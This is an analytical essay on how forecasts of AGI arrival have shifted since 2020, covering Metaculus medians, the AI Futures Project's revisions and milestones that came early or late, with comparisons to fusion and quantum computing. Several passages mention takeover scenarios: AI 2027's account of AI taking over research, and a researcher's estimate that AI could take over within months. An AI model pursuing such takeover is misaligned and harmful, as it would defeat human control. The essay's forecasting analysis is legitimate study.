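| Knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences whose pronouns make sense only with everyday knowledge | An average of 90% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions from many subjects |
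| Problem-solving | Beating three-quarters of students on SAT math, working from images of the pages | Solving interview-level programming problems from a benchmark called APPS at the first attempt |
| Action | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

These tests are only rough proxies for AGI, as a summary on Longterm Wiki notes, and it isn't clear how many forecasters have read the criteria.

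Each forecaster submits a probability curve. Metaculus averages everyone's latest curve, and the community median is the date by which the average reaches 50 percent. Newer forecasts count for more. If the forecasts are numbered from oldest to newest, the *n*th has a weight proportional to e^√*n*. With 1,900 forecasts, the latest 60 or so carry half the weight.

### The record since 2020

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the table's 2020 median for the weak question and its medians for both questions in early 2022 and mid-2023. Lifeboat Foundation reposted the article on 18 July 2023, so the latest figures in it are from then or slightly before. The Decoder dates the early-2022 figures only as "about a year" earlier, but they probably predate a steep fall early in 2022. The October 2022 medians are the ones Hadshar cites. Most later rows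 come from stored copies of Metaculus pages, whose figures may be somewhat older than the storage dates.

| When | Weakly general | Horizon | General | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2050 | 30 years | about 2070 | 50 years |
| Early 2022 | Oct 2042 | 21 | mid-2057 | 35 |
| Oct 2022 | 2028 | 5–6 | 2040 | 17–18 |
| Mid-2023 | Jan 2026 | 2.5 | Oct 2031 | 8.2 |
| Dec 2024 | Dec 2026 | 2.0 | about 2031 | 6–7 |
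| Feb 2025 | – | – | Apr 2030 | 5.2 |
| Jul–Aug 2025 | May 2027 | 1.8 | Jul 2032 | 6.9 |
| Late Oct 2025 | Oct 2027 | 2.0 | Jun 2033 | 7.6 |
| Late Feb 2026 | Feb 2028 | 2.0 | Apr 2033 | 7.1 |
| Mid-Mar 2026 | – | – | Sep 2032 | 6.5 |
| Jul 2026 | Sep 2027 | 1.1 | Nov 2030 | 4.3 |

The newest medians, from Metaculus in July 2026, have wide ranges. For general AI, the middle 50% of the forecast probability lies between March 2028 and October 2036.

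The date slopes differ enormously from one period to the next.

| Period | Weakly general | General |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to early 2022 | −4 | −8 |
| Early 2022 to mid-2023 | −12 | −18 |
| Mid-2023 to Dec 2024 | 0.6 | about 0 |
| Dec 2024 to Feb 2026 | 1.0 | about 1.5 |
| Feb to Jul 2026 | −1 | −6 |

Reversals are not visible even in these averages. For example, the general date drifted later during 2021, then moved sharply earlier. The slope means almost nothing over very short periods. The general median moved seven months earlier, a slope of about −13, between the charts in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* and *Metaculus AGI Question*, which end 17 days apart in February and March 2026.

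Almost all the movement toward earlier dates happened before the middle of 2023. Over the next three years, the general date moved less than a year, from October 2031 to November 2030, and the horizon halved mainly because time passed. The weak date moved 20 months later over the same period, a slope of about 0.55. The popular view that AGI dates are rapidly getting earlier therefore fits 2022 and early 2023 much better than the following two and a half years, which it describes poorly.

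### Two years away for fourteen months

In the 14 months from December 2024 to February 2026, the forecast date on the weak question moved 14 months later. Weakly general AI stayed two years away, as in the joke about fusion.

Forecasters who had learned only that the system hadn't arrived should have postponed their median date by more than they did. In December 2024 the Metaculus community gave a 25 percent chance of arrival by September 2025, 50 percent by December 2026 and 75 percent by October 2029. A straight line between the first two dates gives 33 percent by February 2026. If we rule out that third of the probability, the new median is the date at which the original forecast reached 67 percent. That date is November 2028 with a straight line between December 2026 and October 2029, or about September 2028 with a constant hazard between the quartiles. The actual median in February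 2026 was February 2028, about seven to nine months earlier.

On the general question, by contrast, the passage of time explains at most half of the median's slip over the same period. In February 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave a 25 percent chance by October 2026, a median of April 2030 and a 75 percent chance by April 2038. If they had put about 10 percent of the probability on dates before late October 2025, the passing of those dates without AGI would have moved the median to between June and November 2031. It moved to June 2033. The rest of the slip came from other causes, such as disappointing news or a change in who was forecasting.

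The weak question's odd criteria may also explain why its horizon has stayed constant. The Loebner contest last ran in 2019, and AI companies have little reason to show that a chatbot can explore a 1984 video game under the required conditions. For a forecaster who thinks that systems could already pass, or nearly pass, the remaining uncertainty is whether anyone will run the tests and whether Metaculus will accept the result. Both could happen in any year, and there is no particular reason for the chance to rise. If the chance is 29 percent every year, the median wait stays at two years until the question resolves.

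This probably explains only part of the pattern. A forecaster who was waiting only for a test would have no reason to change the date when AI improved, yet in the first half of 2026 the weak date moved five months earlier and the general date moved more than two years earlier. In 2025, both dates had moved later, as had those of forecasters who don't use Metaculus's tests. So the community was still responding to news about AI, as well as allowing for any delay it expected from the testing.

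A record this short is also only weak evidence against the forecasts. If a technology has a median wait of two years, there is a 67 percent chance that it won't arrive in the next 14 months. If the median wait is 30 years, there is the same chance that it won't arrive in the next 17 years or so.

### What besides evidence could move the median

The early medians rest on so few people that a handful of new forecasters could move them by years. According to The Decoder, the weak question had about 20 forecasters at the start and 747 by mid-2023. The number reached 1,554 in December 2024 and 1,663 in July 2025, when Metaculus forecasters gave a date of May 2027. One early forecaster, Eli Lifland, gave 2041 in 2020, although the community had started at 2050.

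An increase in forecasters can't easily explain the later movements. Their number doubled between mid-2023 and the end of 2024, but the weak date moved only 11 months, which is less than the time that passed. The newcomers either agreed with the existing forecasters or copied them. Turnover among the most recent forecasters is harder to rule out because of the weighting. If 60 people with early dates update after a product launch and nobody else does, they make up half the community forecast. Readers can't tell from the public totals how much of a change came from revisions and how much from new people.

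People who choose to forecast AI may also differ from other forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a separate contest with 421 participants, most of whom heard about it through an AI newsletter or its outreach on X. Participants tended to be junior and to expect AGI fairly soon, though some had strong forecasting records. But correcting for this kind of selection can be a mistake. In 2021 Lifland kept his AGI median at 2060 partly because he thought people interested in AI were biased toward early dates, but four years later his median was 2031.

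Copying is easy on Metaculus because visitors can see the current median before they answer. On Manifold's *AGI When?*, a play-money prediction market, one trader noticed that a large gap with Metaculus had closed and that both sites gave 2030, although they defined AGI differently. The traders may have copied Metaculus, or both groups may have reacted to the same news. Because the definitions differ, the agreement is poor evidence that either date is right. But around the end of 2025, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market with the same criteria as the Metaculus question, had an expected year of 2036, while the Metaculus median was 2033. This gap may not reflect a disagreement, because Manifold's figure is an average and Metaculus's is a median.

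Forecasters also get little reward for predicting distant dates accurately. Metaculus scores forecasters to encourage accuracy, but no one knows who was right until a question resolves, and the general question can stay open until December 2199. In August 2025 the community gave a 1.4 percent probability to a later date.

Suppose a forecaster gets a logarithmic score when AGI arrives, and values points 5 percent less for every year she has to wait. She does best by discounting the probability she gives to later dates at the same rate. If she expects a constant hazard with a median wait of 20 years, her best strategy is to report a median of about eight years. If AGI hadn't arrived a year later, she would report eight again, just as her honest forecast would stay at 20. An impatient crowd could therefore give dates much earlier than it expects without having an unusual date slope, so impatience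 doesn't explain the plunge in 2022 unless people suddenly became more impatient.

Prediction markets partly solve this problem, because traders can sell before AGI arrives. One commenter on Manifold gave a worried trader that advice. But the trader's profit then depends on what other people believe at the time of the sale, which is a further reason to follow the crowd.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

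Individual forecasters who explain each revision avoid turnover. The most detailed record comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027.

Its forecasts cover several milestones. The Automated Coder milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The group defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The medians below are for AGI, and those up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our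 AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| Nov 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (Dec) | 2050 (Jul) |
| Jan 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Apr 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Jul–Aug 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| Nov 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| Jan 2026 | Dec 2030 | Jan 2035 |
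| Apr 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's earliest median dates are inferred from probabilities he gave at the time. In 2018 he gave a 30 percent chance of human-level AI by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised it to 40 percent. The group reads these as medians of "maybe" 2070 and 2050, while a constant hazard rate would give 2061 and 2047. His 2030 date from November 2020 was for a "point of no return", so some of the drop from 2050 to 2030 may come from the change of milestone.

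Kokotajlo's date stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, then slipped by about three and a half years in one year. A forecaster who starts out knowing nothing about the hazard would move the date by two years for each year of waiting, so waiting alone probably doesn't explain the change. Kokotajlo gave other reasons, including a new argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work, and slower progress than in *AI 2027*. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) shows how dates can move later while progress speeds up. The length of software task that AI could complete was doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024, but Greenblatt had seen good arguments for a much faster pace.

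These forecasters aren't independent of each other. Kokotajlo mentioned a conversation with Greenblatt when he gave his date of late 2029. Lifland's median moved from 2038 to 2035 in 2024, which he later attributed at least partly to spending time around people with earlier dates.

Newspapers exaggerated the 2025 slippage. The title *AI 2027* refers to Kokotajlo's mode, the year he considered most likely. Several articles compared that year with the output of the group's new model, which used Lifland's estimates by default, and *The Washington Post* also compared it with Kokotajlo's new median. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author of the scenario, Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out, and other team members had later dates. His median slipped by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, not three and a half.

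### Earlier again in 2026

In the next revision, the April *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) instead moved their AGI medians earlier, by about a year and a half. Kokotajlo's date for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Simple arithmetic roughly reproduces the change in Kokotajlo's forecast. In January he expected an Automated Coder in about 47 months. He then cut his estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete from 5.5 months to 4, which shortens the wait to 34 months. He also lowered the length of task an Automated Coder would need to complete, from three years of a person's work to one. This saves 1.6 doublings, or about six more months, and gives a date of about May 2028. About two-thirds of the change therefore came from a faster measured trend. The rest came from lowering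 the requirement because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him, a judgment that is much harder for others to check.

In August the group added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated a speedup of 2 times and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to 20 times. The speedup minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings. If it doubles every five months, it will get there in 21 months, in May 2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives his overall median, which also used other methods, as November 2027, Halstead's as January 2029 and Lifland's as January 2030.

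Three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him more confident, but the group admits that it may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views. The group also changed its forecasts to assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. This assumption can only bring a date forward, so part of the August shift may not reflect a change of mind.

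The largest revision came on 10 November, five days after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) concluded that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had given even odds of a SAR before 2029. The group now puts the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent, depending on the forecaster.

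METR's estimate implied that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the fastest of the group's model-based forecasts, this had less than a 4 percent chance. A surprise like that should lead forecasters to revise a lot, but it is also a reason to doubt the model, and the group couldn't establish where the model had gone wrong. The group's simpler extrapolations put a SAR between mid-2027 and mid-2028. When it kept only the model's simulations that matched the new speedup, the median was February 2027.

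### Who else moved, and who didn't

Other forecasters revised in the same direction that month. Davidson, who studies whether AI could accelerate its own development, wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that full automation of AI research was closer and approaching faster than he had thought. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected more revisions in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz himself put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. These forecasts are for different events, and most of the revisions responded to the same report, so they add little evidence beyond what the report contains.

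Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then decided that people were updating too quickly. His main objection is that METR studied the automation of AI research, which bears on when a SAR will arrive but not on whether it would quickly lead to AGI. Someone could still doubt that it would, perhaps because AI would still need data from other fields. This objection seems right, and it weakens the group's AGI forecast much more than its SAR forecast. He also thinks Anthropic's extra computing power for experiments may explain about as much of the acceleration as AI's help does. If so, the SAR date should move less as well.

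Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with records of how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, extrapolations from benchmarks overstated the length of tasks AI could complete by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. *AI 2027* overstated it by factors of over 100. The philosopher Dan Williams takes a middle position in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), separating the direction AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go.

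### Could anyone have predicted the revisions?

Sound forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will next revise a probability, although their median dates do move later as time passes without AGI. Over a period of years, these forecasters meet this standard. The Metaculus trend toward earlier dates in 2022 and early 2023 stopped, and anyone who extended the 2025 shift toward later dates would have been wrong within a few months.

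On a scale of months, they do less well. Leaving out August 2026, when his AGI forecast hardly changed, Kokotajlo revised his AGI date ten times between 2018 and November 2026. He moved it earlier four times in a row, then later four times, then earlier twice. His revisions therefore changed direction only twice in nine opportunities. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, two or fewer changes would occur about 9 percent of the time. Lifland's revisions also came in runs, but the two work together, so his record is hardly a separate test. Runs like these suggest under-reaction, as in the economic forecasts that Nordhaus tested, but the evidence is weak, especially because a run of later dates is less surprising when time passes without AGI.

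The chance of arrival by a fixed date is a better test. In January 2025 Kokotajlo gave AGI roughly even odds by the end of 2027. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog noted that he had lowered this to 25 percent and then, in August 2026, to 23. By November the group's range was centered on 50 percent. Falling from 50 to 23 percent and returning looks like overreaction to bad news followed by overreaction to good news. Yet a perfectly rational forecaster who receives news in small pieces would make such a round trip about 30 percent of the time. (The chance of falling from 50 to 23 before reaching 100 is 50/77, and the chance of then climbing back to 50 before reaching zero is 23/50.)

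Mowshowitz thinks many of the November revisions corrected earlier failures to update, because the AI companies had already described how fast they were moving. The group's own August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gives him some support. It cites an adjusted doubling time of 3.5 months and an April survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speedup in coding. Taken at face value, those numbers imply an Automated Coder in early 2027. Kokotajlo instead used five months and a twofold speedup, partly because employees might exaggerate and partly out of deference to more cautious colleagues.

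That caution may still prove right. Tadepalli points out that when OpenAI's researchers were asked how much staff or computing power they would give up to keep their newest models, their answers implied a speedup of only about 1.3 times. He calls the November updates "suspiciously asymmetric". If forecasters revise heavily after a report of acceleration but barely respond to evidence like OpenAI's, the direction of their next revision becomes easier to predict.

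If a forecaster now gives AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2028 and it hasn't arrived by then, their median will have to move to the date by which they had originally given it a 75 percent chance, unless other news changes the forecast. A postponement of that size would not be a sign of bias.

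## Whether intermediate milestones came early or late

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives, but the people who make these forecasts also predict nearer milestones, and many of those predictions can now be checked. They are the best available test of whether forecasters had good reason to move their AGI dates closer. If forecasters moved them out of enthusiasm, they probably also expected too much of AI in the short run, and the nearer milestones should have come later than predicted. If they were responding to real progress, the milestones should have come on time or early.

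This test is limited because machines can reach every nearer milestone early without getting much closer to the last one. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to AGI within ten years and AGI much later. She thinks machines have a 60 percent chance of passing some exam early in the first case and a 50 percent chance in the second. If they pass early, she should raise her chance of AGI within ten years only from 50 to about 55 percent (0.6/1.1). A milestone's timing is strong evidence about the final date only if people who disagree about the date also disagree about the milestone.

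### AI forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 superforecaster tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
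| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results depended on language models improving faster than expected, so they are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones. The superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1-in-32,000 chance of all four happening only if the results were independent.

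The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. So the participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general, which makes their error about AI more informative.

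AI researchers made an even larger mistake about mathematics. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top journals and 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these, about the equations of fluid flow. Todd recounts that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

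Todd quotes the median date for a problem of this kind in AI Impacts' fourth survey, from December 2024, as about 2054. If the two figures are comparable, the forecast date had moved roughly four years later in 14 months, a slope of about 3. That slope implied that the milestone was getting further away, but OpenAI published its solution 21 months after the survey.

AI researchers haven't always predicted milestones too late. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, written for Asterisk soon after ChatGPT came out, Scott Alexander checked the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey and judged the experts "just right" overall. AI had begun writing high-school essays, but it still couldn't fold laundry or beat people at the video game Angry Birds. If he was right, the large errors came after 2022 and mostly concern work done on a computer.

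Members of the LEAP panel made their first forecasts in 2025, when they had already seen ChatGPT and its successors, and they still expected progress to be slower than it was. The median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. An OpenAI model scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, and Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53 percent.

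Todd's comparison includes other milestones that came earlier than forecast. Most forecasters expected AI to complete software tasks that take a person three hours, with 80 percent reliability, by the end of 2026. It could do so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he was on the panel and had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he is open about his own errors. He gave a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a major mathematical problem by the end of 2027. He also predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most of the panel predicted, but AI had reached 94 percent by September.

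He attributes much of this to hedging. Progress sped up in 2024 and continued at the faster rate, but he had set many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one because he didn't know which would continue.

People who followed AI closely did better. The median answers in the 2025 contest that Epoch AI analyzed were mostly near the mark.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
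|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

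Most of these contestants expected human-level AI soon, and if enthusiasm had been driving their dates, they should have overestimated progress. They did that on only one of the five benchmarks, and they underestimated revenue by almost half. An outdated starting figure explains part of the revenue error. Epoch AI estimates that the companies had $6.4 billion in revenue at the end of 2024, but even tripling that gives $19.2 billion, which is still too low.

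### Were company leaders exaggerating?

The exception in Todd's comparison is the heads of AI companies, who expected slightly faster progress than occurred. Developments they predicted in six months generally took six to 18 months, so they underestimated the remaining time by a factor of 1 to 3. If they kept doing that, their forecast date would slip by 0 to 0.67 years per year, so even their horizons would shrink.

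AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September and marked four as wrong. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that it would be writing 90 percent of code by 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. In an older prediction, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said AI would make radiologists obsolete.

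The website's success rate of one in five sounds much worse than Todd's verdict partly because the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions and counts a date missed by six months the same as one missed by decades. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions for the following year, provides a broader record. Of the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 didn't. Even this record is weak evidence of whether AI is early or late, because forecasters can raise their success rate by making safer predictions.

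Company leaders have a reason to exaggerate. A reader of Todd's 2025 article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, objected that it opens with the opinions of leaders who need investment, and compared this to relying on tobacco executives about the safety of tobacco. *The Economist*, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suspects that people may make some of the grandest claims with "at least one eye on marketing". The leaders' predicted dates were too early, as one would expect from this incentive.

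But leaders also see unreleased models and decide what their companies build next, which should help them most with predictions a few months ahead. I wouldn't assume their AGI dates need only the same modest correction. Nobody can yet check how their errors grow over five or ten years.

### A fast scenario and a measured acceleration

*AI 2027* is harder for events to match than the panels' medians because it forecasts fast progress as the most likely course of events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. In July they raised this estimate to about 75 percent, based on preliminary data.

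The results varied a lot between measures. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5 percent. The length of software tasks that AI could complete grew at either 66 or 104 percent of the predicted pace. There are two figures because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. The group's headline figure averages over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions instead gave 75 percent even in February.

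These grades correspond to date slopes of 0.35 and 0.25, by the same arithmetic as for a fusion program on partial funding. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, or 1.75 to 2.75 years after the scenario came out in April 2025. Dividing both intervals by 0.65 gives 2.7 and 4.2 years, which puts the same events between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75 percent, they would fall between August 2027 and the end of 2028. A forecast that slips this slowly is too optimistic, but its horizon still shrinks, unlike the constant horizon in the joke about fusion.

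Progress faster than planned gives a negative slope. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the study behind the November revisions to AGI dates. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. For a forecaster who had assumed the old pace, a doubling gives a slope of −1.

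The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its competitors tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

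Readers can't check all of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But METR took no payment and was free to publish its main conclusions.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI's contribution to AI research as behind the *AI 2027* scenario. By November, Lifland and colleagues had calculated that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The two grades don't measure quite the same thing, but the change shows that an assessment of "late" can become outdated within nine months.

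METR's tests may also become less useful as milestones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. Once a model scores 94 percent on a benchmark, a better model can score only slightly higher.

### Better scores without general ability

Skeptics can accept nearly all of these results. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models are becoming more impressive as fast as people with early AGI dates predict, but more useful only as fast as people with late dates predict. On this view, companies train their models on the kinds of problems found in benchmarks, which are unusually neat. RE-Bench was meant to measure AI's ability to do AI research, but its tasks give quick feedback and few of them run in parallel. Real research involves millions of lines of code,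 and it is much harder to tell whether something has worked.

The 2025 contest supports the skeptics on one point, since contestants who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. The latter did slightly better, though that could be chance. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades. They disagree more about what benchmark scores mean than about how fast the scores will rise. As in the contest, accuracy in the tournament revealed little about long-run views, with accuracy on the first 38 questions almost uncorrelated with participants' views about dangers by 2100.

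Altman's prediction about the workforce is the skeptics' favorite example. A software developer commenting on Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* says that AI is very useful and has really changed the industry, but that developers now have to build and debug the loops in which AI works, and these loops sometimes fail. This is real progress, but it is still far from an employee who needs no supervision.

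Some measures of usefulness also exceeded forecasts. Customers were paying AI companies nearly twice as much as the contestants had predicted. AI assisted with 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, while most LEAP forecasters had expected 4 percent. The mathematics results are also hard to attribute to practice on familiar questions, because nobody knew the answers. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new ideas, but he changed his mind.

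These milestones do not establish general ability, because companies will pay a lot for a tool that does one part of a job well, and mathematical proofs are easier to check than most work. Todd also notes that AI has so far had no large effect on economic output or employment, as he and most other forecasters had predicted. The milestones are strong evidence that enthusiasm alone did not shorten AGI forecasts, but much weaker evidence about how long the remaining work will take.

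### Laser fusion reached ignition ten years late

Fusion ignition, a well-known recent milestone, came about ten years later than planned. When the National Ignition Facility opened in 2009, its scientists planned to achieve ignition by the end of September 2012. They achieved it in December 2022, when they fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a target and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy out.

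The laser scientists expected to wait three and a half years and waited nearly 14. They underestimated the wait by a factor of almost four, which corresponds to an average date slope of 0.74. AI company leaders, the closest equivalent, were wrong by a factor of up to three on much shorter predictions. The two groups of insiders are proportionally closer than their reputations suggest, but an error of a factor of three on a six-month wait means a delay of one year, while the laser scientists' milestone came ten years late.

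Outsiders watching in 2020 were, if anything, too pessimistic. The Metaculus question *When will a fusion reactor reach ignition?* (Mati_Roy, 2020) drew forecasts from 138 people, and their final forecast was 21 March 2024, 15 months after the successful shot. The forecasters received no score, because Metaculus closed the question as ambiguous on 16 December 2022, within two weeks of the shot. Physicists use "ignition" in more than one sense. It can mean that fusion heats the fuel faster than the fuel loses heat, which the laboratory had achieved in August 2021, or that the shot reaches scientific gain.

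Reaching ignition also brought the final milestone only a little closer. In late 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected that by October 2043 a fusion reactor would produce more energy than its whole plant draws, and that by July 2051 fusion would supply 0.1% of the world's energy. The laser laboratory had shown that ignition was possible, but it had built its lasers for weapons research, not for a power plant. Magnetic fusion depends on different machines, including ITER, whose schedule has slipped repeatedly.

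### Quantum companies kept their promises about qubits

IBM appears to have a good record of meeting its milestones. In September 2020 it promised chips with 127 qubits in 2021, 433 in 2022 and 1,121 in 2023, and it announced each one in the promised year. IonQ reached 64 "algorithmic qubits", a measure it devised, in September 2025, three months ahead of its target.

A company that writes its own roadmap can choose milestones it expects to meet and replace them later. In 2022 IBM added a machine with more than 4,000 qubits to its roadmap for 2025. It later moved toward smaller chips with fewer errors, and at the end of 2025 its new flagship chip had 120 qubits. The change may well have been sensible, because under the formula Sevilla and Riedel used for their hardware forecast, cutting the error rate from 0.5 to 0.1 percent is worth as much as having 12 times as many qubits. But IBM's early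 successes were in qubit count, which it later stopped treating as its main measure.

Error-correction milestones are more closely related to code-breaking, and physicists reached them late. The American roadmap of the early 2000s set a goal of running a simple algorithm on several error-corrected qubits by 2012. At the end of 2018, Dyakonov wrote that nobody had done it yet. The nearest match came in December 2023, about 11 years after the deadline, when a team led by Harvard ran algorithms on as many as 48 error-corrected qubits. In 2024, Google showed that its error rate fell as it used more physical qubits for each error-corrected one. A code-breaking machine needs errors to fall in this way.

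Quantum computing has a mixed record. Companies have largely met their targets on time, but an older scientific target was about as late as laser ignition. The pace has improved recently, which is consistent with the slightly earlier dates experts have given since 2022, but this improvement has lasted only a few years.

### What happens if money and computing power stop growing

AI may have reached its milestones early because companies kept investing more in it. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that revenue at the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Revenue pays for computing power, which produces better models, which bring in more revenue. American fusion research, by contrast, had no product to sell and depended on Congress for funding.

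Experiments are also much cheaper and quicker in AI than in fusion. The laser laboratory can fire only a few times a day at most, and few of its shots are attempts at record energy. An AI company can run as many trials at once as its computers allow. Extra funding therefore allows more AI experiments almost immediately, while in fusion it often goes toward a machine that starts up ten years later.

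If growing inputs explain why milestones came early, later ones could come late. Suppose the next milestone needs 64 times as much computing power as companies use today. If computing power grows fourfold every year, they will reach it in three years (4³ = 64). If it only doubles every year, they will need six. If growth stops, computing power alone will never get them there. Forecasts that still assume fourfold growth will then keep putting the milestone three years away, the kind of constant horizon that stalled budgets gave fusion.

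Revenue growth has to slow somewhat. Revenue of $100 billion in July 2026, growing eightfold each year, would reach $6.4 trillion by July 2028, about a fifth of the American economy. When they graded *AI 2027*, Lifland and Kokotajlo already expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow. They calculated that this slowdown would move the scenario's rapid takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, without counting AI's help with research.

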